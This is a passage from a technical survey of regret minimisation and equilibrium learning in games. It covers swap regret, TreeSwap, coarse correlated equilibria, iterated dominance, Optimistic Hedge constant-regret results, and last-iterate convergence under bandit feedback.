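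If each copy runs Exp3, this gives a bound of order $m\sqrt{mT\log m}$. Ito improved the bound in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (2020) by drawing one copy at random each round and giving it the whole payoff. If copy $j$ is active in $T_j$ rounds, its regret is about $\sqrt{mT_j\log m}$. The $T_j$ add up to $T$, so the total is at most about $m\sqrt{T\log m}$. Gilles Stoltz had reached the same order in 2005, but with an algorithm that takes exponential time. Ito also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{mT\log m}$. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt m$ in regret, or $m$ in the number of rounds.

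*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that the early guarantees for bandit swap regret assumed an oblivious adversary, so they did not strictly apply to games. Huang and Pan (2023), in *A Near-optimal High-probability Swap-regret Upper Bound for Multi-agent Bandits*, close this gap by using Exp3-IX for the copies. They analyse the copies together rather than applying the known bound to each one, because the realised swap regret equals the sum of the copies' regrets only on average. They prove that the realised swap regret is at most of order $m\sqrt{T\log(m/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. If all players use the algorithm, their joint frequencies are an $\varepsilon$-CE after about $m^2\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with $\delta$ small enough to cover every player. One of their motivating cases is a computer network in which each host sets its transmission rate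 and knows nothing about the others.

### Very large action sets

Running one copy of the learning algorithm per action is impractical when each action is a complete poker strategy. In 2023, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently found a way to avoid this. Dagan and colleagues called theirs TreeSwap.

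Both rely on the fact that a player whose mixed strategy never changes has no more swap regret than external regret. Replacing each action $j$ with $\phi(j)$ turns one fixed mixed strategy into another, and no fixed mixed strategy beats the best single action. A swap can gain more only if the player's strategy changes over time, because the player's action then gives information about when it was played. But a player who never changes strategy learns nothing, so TreeSwap combines learners that change their strategies at different speeds.

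Suppose the game lasts $T=M^d$ rounds. The player runs $d$ layers of an ordinary no-regret algorithm, numbered from 0 to $d-1$. Each copy in layer $i$ runs for $M^{d-i}$ rounds, split into $M$ equal blocks. It keeps its strategy fixed during a block, then updates once using the block's average payoffs. After its last block, a new copy replaces it. With $M=30$ and $d=2$, for example, layer 0 updates every 30 rounds, while layer 1 updates every round and restarts every 30. The player mixes equally over the $d$ current strategies.

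The proof is short. Let $R_i$ be the average payoff of layer $i$. Let $S_i$ be the average payoff from choosing the best fixed action separately for each stretch of $M^{d-i}$ rounds. Each copy has average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, so $S_i-R_i\le\varepsilon$. The strategies in layer $i$ stay fixed for stretches of $M^{d-i-1}$ rounds, so no swap can raise that layer's payoff above $S_{i+1}$. Layer $i$ therefore has an average swap regret of at most $S_{i+1}-R_i$, which we can split into $S_i-R_i$ and $S_{i+1}-S_i$. The first part is at most $\varepsilon$. When we add up the layers, the second parts collapse to $S_d-S_0$, which is at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The player mixes equally over $d$ layers, so its average swap regret is at most

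$$\varepsilon+\frac1d .$$

The number of actions $m$ affects the number of rounds only through $M$. With full information, $M$ can be about $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ and $d$ about $1/\varepsilon$, so the method takes $(\log m/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. Blum and Mansour's method needs about $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, so the new method is exponentially better in $m$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ but far worse in $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Blum and Mansour's method takes about 700,000 rounds and the new one more than $10^{28}$.

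The large number of rounds is largely unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein prove that even an oblivious adversary can force swap regret of order $\min\{T/\log T,\sqrt{m^{1-o(1)}T}\}$, so getting the average down to $\varepsilon$ takes either exponentially many rounds in $1/\varepsilon$ or nearly $m/\varepsilon^2$. The adversary that Dagan and colleagues use for a similar bound moves through the leaves of a binary tree and rewards actions on the path from the root to the current leaf, with higher rewards for deeper ones. A learner that plays one action on the path would have done better with the next one down. The adversary may replace an action with a twin halfway through its time on the path, so the learner cannot make up the loss later. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for players who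 choose points from general convex sets in $d$ dimensions, where no algorithm can guarantee an average swap regret of $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ without exponentially many rounds in $d$.

Under bandit feedback, a player has to try each action at least once, so the number of rounds cannot be logarithmic in $m$. The bandit version of TreeSwap replaces each round of the original with about $m$ rounds so that the copies can estimate their payoffs. The guarantees for average swap regret $\varepsilon$, up to constant factors, are as follows.

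| Algorithm or limit | Rounds under bandit feedback |
|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour with Exp3 | $m^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ito; Huang and Pan | $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Dagan and colleagues | $m\,(\log m/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Lower bound (Ito) | $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |

The bandit version of TreeSwap matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for a fixed accuracy. Dagan and colleagues prove their guarantee for an oblivious adversary and state that the technique extends to adaptive ones. The lower bound assumes a worst-case opponent, so players who all follow the same rule might do better.

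A player need not try every action if the actions share components. Take a driver who chooses a route of up to $s$ segments in a network of $d$ road segments. There may be as many as $d^s$ routes, but the payoff of each is a sum over its segments, so one trip also tells the driver something about other routes that overlap with it. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, run learners at several speeds on such problems. From the total payoff of the chosen route, the algorithm estimates a payoff for every segment and passes the same estimates to all the learners. Its swap regret is at most

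$$45\,T\,\frac{\log(d\log T)}{\log T},$$

and for common problems such as route choice, each round takes only polynomial time in $d$, $s$ and $\log T$.

This is the first bound of its kind that does not grow polynomially with the number of routes, but it is far from practical. Even with ten segments, it does not improve on the trivial bound of $T$ until $T$ exceeds $10^{100}$. It also holds only in expectation and against an oblivious adversary. Players who learn against each other would need a high-probability bound on realised swap regret, and Kontogiannis and colleagues leave open whether one is possible.

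### How weak a CCE can be

CCE takes fewer rounds to reach than CE, but stopping at CCE carries a risk, as the following game shows. Two players earn 1 each if they match on A or B and 0 otherwise. Action C counts as A, but a player who uses it earns 0.1 less.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.9 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −0.1 |
| **C** | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

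C is strictly dominated, because A yields 0.1 more whatever the other player does. Suppose the players are at (C, C) half the time and at (B, B) the other half. Each earns 0.95 on average. A player who committed to A or B would match only half the time and earn 0.5, and one who committed to C would earn 0.4. The distribution is therefore a CCE, by a margin of 0.45, even though both players use a dominated action half the time. If we add an action D that counts as B but yields 0.1 less, then half (C, C) and half (D, D) is a CCE that uses only dominated actions. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk gave an example of this kind in 2013.

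The players earn so much from coordinating that their external regret is negative despite the small, permanent loss from playing C. The loss does appear in swap regret, since replacing C with A would gain 0.1 every time. Exp3 would also drop C eventually, because A's lead over C in estimated payoff grows by about 0.1 per round, but the CCE guarantee alone does not ensure this.

### Dominance in several steps

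An exact CE never uses a dominated action, nor one that becomes dominated after the players discard others. Approximate CE are much less reliable. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, show this with a game they call "diamond in the rough". Each player names a number from 1 to $K$ and earns that number, but pays a penalty $c$ for going too high. The row player may exceed the column player's number by at most one, and the column player may not exceed the row player's at all. With $K=3$ and $c=10$, the unscaled payoffs are:

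| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| **2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| **3** | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

For the row player, action 2 always beats action 1. Once the row player drops action 1, action 2 also beats action 1 for the column player. Once the column player drops action 1, action 3 beats action 2 for the row player, and once the row player drops action 2, action 3 beats action 2 for the column player. Only (3, 3) survives, and it is the game's only correlated equilibrium and the best outcome for both players.

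A referee can get very close to a correlated equilibrium (CE) without ever recommending the game's equilibrium. Suppose the referee draws the action pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100 : 1,000. A column player told to play 2 would gain 1 by switching to 3 if the row player has 3, but would lose 12 if the row player has 2. The row player has 2 one time in eleven, so obeying is better. The same risk makes it better to obey every other recommendation except the row player's "1", which the referee gives only once in 1,111 draws. The average gain from disobeying is therefore less than 0.001, and each extra step in this chain of pairs makes it about ten times smaller. For $K=c=10$, Wu and colleagues calculate that a $10^{-9}$-CE may never include the equilibrium and may give the players at most half their equilibrium payoffs.

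Learning algorithms do get stuck in this way. Wu and colleagues study dual averaging with learning rates that never increase, a family that includes exponential weights and fictitious play. They prove that if $c\ge3K^2$, then with probability at least 1/4 one of the players puts negligible weight on its equilibrium action in the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds. For $K=20$, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even when the players see the exact expected payoff of every action, so bandit noise is not the cause.

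The delay has the same cause as the lengthening runs in Shapley's game. An action pays well before it becomes dominated, and the player weighs old rounds as heavily as new ones. Offsetting those early payoffs takes a number of rounds proportional to the number already played, so each elimination multiplies the total time by a constant factor.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Exp3-DH (for "diminishing history"), gives less weight to older payoffs. Before adding the estimates from round $t$, a player multiplies its accumulated scores by $(t/(t+1))^\beta$, so a payoff from round $\tau$ ends up with a weight of about $(\tau/t)^\beta$. If every dominated action is worse by at least $\Delta$, each elimination now multiplies the time needed by about $(1+8/\Delta)^{1/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta$ close to the number of eliminations needed, the product of these factors is only about $1+8/\Delta$. When everyone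 uses the rule, the probabilities of all iteratively dominated actions become small after polynomially many rounds and, with high probability, stay small. This is last-iterate convergence, whereas the CCE and CE guarantees concern only play averaged over all rounds.

In simulations with 20 actions per player and 100 million rounds, the standard algorithms completed only five or six of the 38 eliminations, while Exp3-DH got much further. Wu and colleagues also simulated George Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers cannot judge quality and will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of the best cars withdraw, the average quality falls, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Exp3-DH speeds up the eliminations in this game as well, so the market collapses sooner.

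Setting $\beta$ safely requires an upper bound on the number of eliminations, such as the total number of actions of all players, which a bandit learner may not know. Exp3-DH also has no regret guarantee, so the players may avoid dominated actions without reaching an equilibrium. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that does both. An action is rationalizable if it survives every round of elimination. Checking whether a given action is rationalizable can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, but finding one profile of rationalizable actions is easy. The players start from any profile, each tests all its actions against the current profile, they all switch to their best replies, and they repeat the process. If a profile survives some number of eliminations, the best replies to it survive at least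 one more. In the three-number game, this leads from (1, 1) to (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3).

Starting from such a profile, Wang and colleagues learn an $\varepsilon$-CCE that uses only actions surviving elimination by a margin of $\Delta$. If $L$ rounds of elimination are needed, this takes about $Lnm/\Delta^2+nm/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an $\varepsilon$-CE, the second term becomes $nm^2/\min\{\varepsilon^2,\Delta^2\}$. The players need a shared schedule, even though they never see one another's payoffs, because the others must keep their actions fixed while one player tests its own.

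## How much does it cost to see only one's own payoff?

Suppose a player has ten actions and wants its average external regret to be at most 0.01, whatever the other players do. With full-information feedback it can use Hedge, another name for multiplicative weights, whose regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(T\ln m)/2}$ if the learning rate suits $T$. With bandit feedback it can use Exp3, whose bound is $\sqrt{2mT\ln m}$. Dividing each bound by $T$ and setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

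$$T_{\text{full}}=\frac{\ln m}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{2.303}{0.0002}\approx 11{,}500,\qquad T_{\text{bandit}}=\frac{2m\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{46.05}{0.0001}\approx 460{,}000 .$$

Exp3 needs 40 times as many rounds as Hedge. A factor of ten comes from the missing information, and the other factor of four comes from the proofs, because the usual analysis of Hedge uses a sharper inequality. Against arbitrary opponents, a bandit learner therefore needs roughly $m$ times as many rounds as a learner with full information, and both need a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The gap is much wider in self-play, where every player runs the same rule.

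### Opponents who change slowly

Hedge needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds because an adversary may choose every payoff to hurt it. Other learners usually adjust their strategies a little at a time, so the payoffs in one round resemble those in the last. Optimistic Hedge exploits this by counting the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next ones. If $U^t(k)$ is what action $k$ would have earned in total over the first $t$ rounds, the player sets

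$$x^{t+1}(k)\;\propto\;e^{\eta\,(U^t(k)+u^t(k))} .$$

Ordinary Hedge leaves out the second term, which amounts to forecasting that all actions will earn the same. Suppose the opponent in Chicken dares with probability 0.10 in one round and 0.11 in the next. Dare's lead over Yield then falls from 0.70 to 0.67. The optimistic forecast of 0.70 is off by 0.03, while Hedge's implicit forecast of 0 is off by 0.67.

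Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, use a bound that makes the benefit precise. For learning rates up to 1/8,

$$\mathrm{Reg}^T\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta}{3}D-\frac{\eta}{3}V .$$

Here $V$ is the sum over all rounds of the variance of the previous round's payoffs across the player's actions, weighted by the player's current strategy, and $D$ is the same sum for the change in payoffs since the previous round. If everyone learns at rate $\eta$, strategies and payoffs move by order $\eta$ per round, so $D$ is at most of order $\eta^2T$. Ignoring $V$ and the size of the game leaves a bound of order $1/\eta+\eta^3T$, and choosing $\eta=T^{-1/4}$ makes this order $T^{1/4}$. Vasilis Syrgkanis, Alekh Agarwal, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire obtained this rate in 2015. Optimism is essential, because when both players of a general-sum game run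 ordinary Hedge at the same fixed rate, no guarantee better than order $\sqrt T$ is possible for both. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, credits that result to Xi Chen and Binghui Peng.

Later improvements came from using $V$. If $D$ is at most half of $V$ plus a constant, the regret stays bounded. That condition fails only when payoffs oscillate quickly, changing a lot relative to their size. In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich showed that payoffs in self-play are very smooth: their changes are small, the changes of those changes are smaller still, and so on. This brought regret down to a power of $\log T$. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) reduced it to $\log T$, and Dagan and colleagues have a shorter proof of the same bound. Over a window of about $\log T$ rounds, the payoffs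 nearly follow a polynomial of low degree, which cannot change much unless it is also large.

### Regret that stops growing

For years nobody knew whether individual regret in general-sum games could stay below a constant forever. In the summer of 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* showed that it can. Both replace the one-step forecast with one that extrapolates from several past rounds. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* then reached a much smaller constant with a simpler rule.

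| Year | Learning rule | Each player's regret, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | One-step optimism | $\sqrt n\,\log m\;T^{1/4}$ |
| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players only | $(\log m)^{5/6}\,T^{1/6}$ |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | $n\log m\,\log^4T$ |
| 2022 | Optimism with a logarithmic penalty | $nm\log T$ |
| 2025 | Optimism with cautious learning rates | $n\log^2m\,\log T$ |
| 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt n\,\log m\,\log T$ |
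| 2026 | Higher-order optimism | $n^{21}\log^4m$, then $n^3\log^2m$ |
| 2026 | Multiplicative optimism | $\sqrt n\,\log m$ |

Ha (2026) proved in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that plain Optimistic Hedge also has bounded regret for any sufficiently small constant learning rate, but the proof is non-constructive and does not show how the bound depends on the size of the game. Dagan and colleagues found that with two players, a learning rate proportional to $1/m$ keeps regret below order $m\log m$, but in some games with three or more players, at least one player's regret reaches $2^{\Omega(nm)}$.

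The trouble is that a forecast based on the last round can be worse than none. Take a player with two actions, and let the first action's lead over the second be $s^t=a\cos(\omega t)$, with running total $S^t$. For small $\eta$, Optimistic Hedge plays the first action with probability close to $\frac12+\frac{\eta}{4}(S^{t-1}+s^{t-1})$. Relative to tossing a coin, it therefore gains on average

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\Big(\overline{s^tS^{t-1}}+\overline{s^ts^{t-1}}\Big)=\frac{\eta}{4}\Big(-\frac{a^2}{4}+\frac{a^2}{2}\cos\omega\Big)=\frac{\eta a^2}{8}\Big(\cos\omega-\frac12\Big)$$

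per round, where the bars denote averages over time. Neither fixed action does better than the coin in the long run, so a gain reduces the player's regret and a loss adds to it. The player gains if the oscillation takes more than six rounds to repeat. If it takes four, the forecast is out of phase and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Players with a small learning rate $\eta$ would not normally oscillate that fast. Dagan and colleagues therefore give two players a chain of blocks of eight actions, in which each block oscillates twice as fast as the one before, until the last repeats every four rounds. A third player observes the result and incurs the regret. A lower learning rate requires more blocks, so players could avoid this regret by learning at a rate below roughly $2^{-m/8}$. But then the first term of the regret bound, $\ln m/\eta$, is exponential in $m$, and Optimistic Hedge can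 incur nearly that much regret even when payoffs never change. The logarithmic bound still holds because it lets the players lower $\eta$ as the planned number of rounds grows. At a fixed rate, regret may eventually grow linearly, but with a slope that is exponentially small in $1/\eta$.

The remedy is to let each player's learning rate respond to its own results. In Ha and Luo (2026), *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, a player divides its scores by

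$$\beta^{t+1}=\sqrt{\beta^2+\Big(\frac{\hat R^t}{16(1+\ln m)}\Big)^2}$$

instead of multiplying them by a fixed $\eta$. Here $\hat R^t$ is its "soft" regret, which compares its play with the best fixed mixed strategy after a penalty for straying from uniform play. The player slows down when the soft regret is far from zero, including when it is very negative. A player who is beating every fixed action by a wide margin can afford to learn more slowly, and doing so makes it more predictable for the others. Ha and Luo prove that this keeps everyone's regret below $5120\sqrt n\ln m$ forever. With ordinary regret in place of soft regret, the method can fail badly. Slower learning keeps bad actions in use for longer, which raises regret and slows learning further, and Ha and Luo show that regret can then grow linearly.

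These constants are large. With two players and ten actions, the regret bound is about 16,700, so it takes 1.67 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01, compared with 11,500 for ordinary Hedge. The new guarantee needs fewer rounds only when the target is below about 0.00007, the point at which both methods need about 240 million. These figures are based on the proofs, and actual play may do much better. Ha and Luo also ran simulations with learning rates far above those the theorem allows, and the method's regret stayed well below that of Optimistic Hedge.

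The factor $\log m$ cannot be removed in general. Tsuchiya proves that for every deterministic full-information learning rule, there is a zero-sum game with $m$ actions per player in which some player's regret reaches order $\log m$, even if the players see each other's strategies and feedback. Tsuchiya builds the payoff table while the learners run, adding a component after each round that is consistent with everything they have seen but makes their play so far look worse. Each addition uses up about half of the actions still available, so the construction can continue for about $\log_2 m$ rounds.

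Self-play is a strong assumption, but players can protect themselves in case it fails. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* suggests that a player follow the fast rule until its regret exceeds the proven bound, then switch permanently to a method that is safe against any opponent. Regret can exceed the bound only if someone has departed from the rule. Ha and Luo's method needs no switch, since its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log m}$ whatever the others do.

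### Why bandit players lose the fast rates

All of these fast rates assume that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action. A bandit player has to forecast from estimates, which vary even when nothing in the game changes.

Suppose a player chooses uniformly among ten actions, each with a loss of 1/2 in every round. Exp3 estimates a loss of 5 for the action the player took and 0 for the other nine. In nine rounds out of ten, the next nonzero estimate is for a different action, so the estimated losses change sharply although the true ones are constant. Using each estimate as the forecast of the next gives a mean squared error of 4.5 per action, while forecasting zero for every action gives only 2.5. Counting the latest estimate twice therefore adds noise but no useful information. The error term corresponding to $D$ is then of order $T$ instead of $\eta^2T$, and balancing $1/\eta$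 against $\eta T$ gives $\sqrt T$ again.

Players could reduce the noise by keeping their strategies fixed for many rounds and averaging the payoffs, but no method can avoid the basic statistical limit. If the opponent's choice makes no difference and payoffs are noisy, the player faces an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem and needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to tell apart actions whose average payoffs differ by about $\varepsilon$. This holds even in self-play and even if the player sees the opponent's actions. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed in self-play therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon$ with full information and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ with bandit feedback.

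The worst-case problem, however, changes with $T$. If the best machine is better than the others by a fixed margin $\Delta$, a good algorithm has regret of order $\log T/\Delta$ for each inferior machine. This becomes $\sqrt T$, up to the logarithm, only when $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Bounds with such a game-specific constant are called instance-dependent. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves one for zero-sum self-play. Both players use Tsallis-INF, a follow-the-regularised-leader method with the penalty $-2\sum_k\sqrt{x(k)}$, and neither sees the other's actions. If the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and it is pure, their external regret grows only like $\log T$. The constant can be arbitrarily large when other actions are only slightly worse than the equilibrium actions.

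### Regret against the value of the game

Against opponents who may do anything, external regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable under bandit feedback. Several recent papers therefore measure a zero-sum player against the value $v$ of the game, which is what it could guarantee itself if it knew the payoffs. Its value regret is

$$T\,v-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a^t)\Big],$$

where $u(a^t)$ is the player's payoff in round $t$. Value regret is never larger than external regret. It can be far smaller, because it gives the player no duty to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays Rock, a player who averages 1/2 has no value regret but an external regret of $T/2$.

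Low value regret is also much less useful for finding equilibria. The two players' value regrets always add up to zero, because one player's shortfall is the other's surplus. If both play Rock forever, neither has any value regret, but they are not in equilibrium. The results below are about safety against an opponent.

Whether the learner sees the opponent's actions makes a large difference. If it doesn't see them, value regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable, even when the learner knows that the game belongs to a certain finite list of games with two actions each. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the game has a strict pure equilibrium, then even without seeing the opponent's actions, Tsallis-INF has value regret of order $\log T$ against any opponent. The constant depends on the game. Whenever the opponent departs from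 its equilibrium action, a learner who keeps playing its own equilibrium action gains at least some fixed amount, and these gains offset the losses from the mistakes that the departures cause. The finite list must therefore include games without a strict pure equilibrium.

If the learner does see the opponent's actions, it can do nearly as well in every finite zero-sum game. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose value regret is at most $C\log^2T$ against any opponent, where $C$ depends only on the payoff table. Simply estimating the table and playing an equilibrium of the estimate can lead to regret of order $\sqrt T$, even with two actions per player, because the opponent can exploit the same small error round after round. But to exploit it, the opponent must favour some actions over others. Zhang's learner detects this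 imbalance and shifts its strategy to take advantage of it, and the gain offsets the losses from estimation errors.

General-sum games have no value in this sense. A player could still compare its payoff with the amount it can guarantee itself, but in Chicken that amount is only 2.

### Making the current strategies converge

With regret of order $\sqrt t$, the average strategies in a zero-sum game approach equilibrium at rate $t^{-1/2}$, but the strategies being played may keep cycling. Averages are also awkward to compute when a neural network represents the strategy. Since 2023, researchers have therefore sought last-iterate convergence under bandit feedback, where the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium. They measure progress by the gap $g_1+g_2$, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from their current strategies.

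The earliest rate comes from *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The players use a version of Exp3-IX that makes rarely used actions look slightly better than the estimates suggest. In effect, they learn a modified game that has a single equilibrium and pulls their strategies towards it. As the adjustment fades, that equilibrium approaches one of the real game. The gap falls like $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability, or $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds at rate $t^{-1/8}$, compared with 100 at rate $t^{-1/2}$.

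Part of this slowness is unavoidable, as *The Harder Path* proved when it first appeared in 2025. The proof uses a game in which the row player pays a random loss to the column player, with these averages:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| **Bottom** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The number $\varepsilon$ is small and may be positive or negative. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The row player should choose Top with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, so it has to find out the sign of $\varepsilon$. But when the column player tosses a fair coin, Top and Bottom both lose exactly 1/2 on average, so the row player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$.

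Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability $1/2+\delta$ instead. Top's average loss is then $1/2+\delta/3-2\delta\varepsilon$. Changing the sign of $\varepsilon$ changes this loss by $4\delta\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect. The column player could make detection faster by keeping $\delta$ large, but then the last iterate would not converge. If the gap has to be of order $f$ after $T$ rounds, both $\delta$ and the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the row player can detect must be of order $f$. Detection then takes about $1/f^4$ rounds, so $T$ must be at least about $1/f^4$, and $f$ cannot be smaller than order $T^{-1/4}$.

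If only the expected gap has to be small, the column player can set $\delta=1/2$ in a random fraction $f$ of the rounds and toss a fair coin in the rest. The row player then learns from about $Tf$ rounds, each providing $\varepsilon^2$ of information. The condition becomes $Tf^3\ge1$, and the limit improves to $T^{-1/3}$. In *The Harder Path*, the players match this limit by exploring together in a shrinking fraction of rounds and otherwise playing their best estimates. They need a shared random number at the start to synchronise the exploration.

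*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard et al., 2026) removes the need for synchronisation and for knowing the number of rounds in advance. Its algorithm adds the penalty $-\sum_k\log x(k)$, which grows without limit as the probability $x(k)$ of any action $k$ approaches zero. The players therefore keep trying every action, and no single noisy estimate can move their strategies too far. With high probability, the gap in every round $t$ is at most of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

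Another approach is to play the average. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each player runs an ordinary learning rule privately and uses the running average $\bar x^t$ of its suggestions $x^1,\dots,x^t$ as its actual strategy. The rule needs to know what would have happened if everyone had played $x^t$, which nobody did. With payoffs that are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover this by subtraction, as

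$$u(\cdot,x^t)=t\,u(\cdot,\bar x^t)-(t-1)\,u(\cdot,\bar x^{t-1}) .$$

Under bandit feedback, the factor $t$ magnifies estimation errors, so players have to hold each average for many rounds. The resulting rate is $t^{-1/5}$.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to zero-sum games in which players choose points from convex sets, for example ways of dividing a budget. Phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds, so the first $t$ phases take about $t^4$ rounds. Within a phase, the estimates become accurate enough for an optimistic rule to bring the average within order $1/t$ of equilibrium, which gives a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability. To learn about a distant point $z$ without playing it, a player alternates between $\bar x$ and $(1-\lambda)\bar x+\lambda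 z$ for a tiny $\lambda$, and divides the difference in payoffs by $\lambda$. This works because players in this model see the exact payoff of the points they choose. If they saw the payoff of a randomly drawn action, dividing by $\lambda$ would greatly magnify the noise. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with those for finite games, even though the exponent is the same.

### What seeing the opponent's action is worth

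The $T^{-1/4}$ limit depends on the row player not knowing whether the column player chose Left or Right. If the row player sees the choice, it can estimate all four entries directly, and a column player who tosses a fair coin provides plenty of data on each. Firms can often see their rivals' prices. Both actions are also visible in learning from human preferences, when one algorithm picks the two responses that a user compares.

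Even so, convergence in every round is not easy. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, give this example of losses to the row player, where $\varepsilon$ is small and unknown:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| **3** | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

The gap at (3, 3) is $2\varepsilon$. To measure it, the players must sometimes visit (2, 3) or (3, 2), where the gap is more than 1. A slot-machine player avoids this problem because pulling a lever gives information about that lever. Hait and colleagues' players never rule out an action. They estimate the payoff table, solve the estimated game with the same logarithmic penalty, play the solution for twice as long as the previous one, and repeat. The gap falls like $t^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for average strategies.

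Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improves the dependence on the number of actions to the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, and compares the guarantees that hold with high probability in every round:

| Opponent's actions | Result | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds to reach $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Cai and colleagues | $m^{1/2}\,t^{-1/8}$ | $m^4/\varepsilon^8$ |
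| Hidden | Playing the average | $m^{1/5}\,t^{-1/5}$ | $m/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Hidden | Fiegel and colleagues | $m^2\,t^{-1/4}$ | $m^8/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Seen | Hait and colleagues | $m^2\,t^{-1/2}$ | $m^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Seen | Zhang | $m^{1/2}\,t^{-1/2}$ | $m/\varepsilon^2$ |

Fiegel and colleagues' method has the best exponent for hidden actions, but in practice its guarantee is weaker than that of playing the average. With ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is a trillion rounds, compared with a million for playing the average. Their bound is better only when $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-7}$. The factor $m^2$ comes from Zhang's reading of their proof, which was not designed to keep it small, so it may well overstate the number of rounds needed. When the players see each other's actions, Zhang's method needs about a thousand rounds by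 the same calculation.

### Which of these results hold in general-sum games

The fast full-information rates hold in general-sum games. If every player's regret stays below a constant $C$, the average joint play over $T$ rounds is a $C/T$-CCE in any finite game. Dagan and colleagues cite a 2026 result that bounds swap regret by a constant that is polynomial in the size of the game, which gives the same $1/T$ rate for CE.

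Lower bounds for zero-sum games also apply to general-sum games, because zero-sum games are a special case. A bandit rule that made current strategies converge in every general-sum game could not do so faster than $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability, since it would also have to work in the game with Left and Right. The algorithms that match such bounds do not carry over, because the proofs of the logarithmic bandit bounds, the value-regret bounds and the last-iterate rates all use the zero-sum property. In two-player Chicken, playing the average would reproduce the separate averages of the underlying rule, but these need not be an equilibrium. In Zhang's last-iterate method, each player also tracks its opponent's calculations, which is possible only because it can infer the opponent's payoff from its own.

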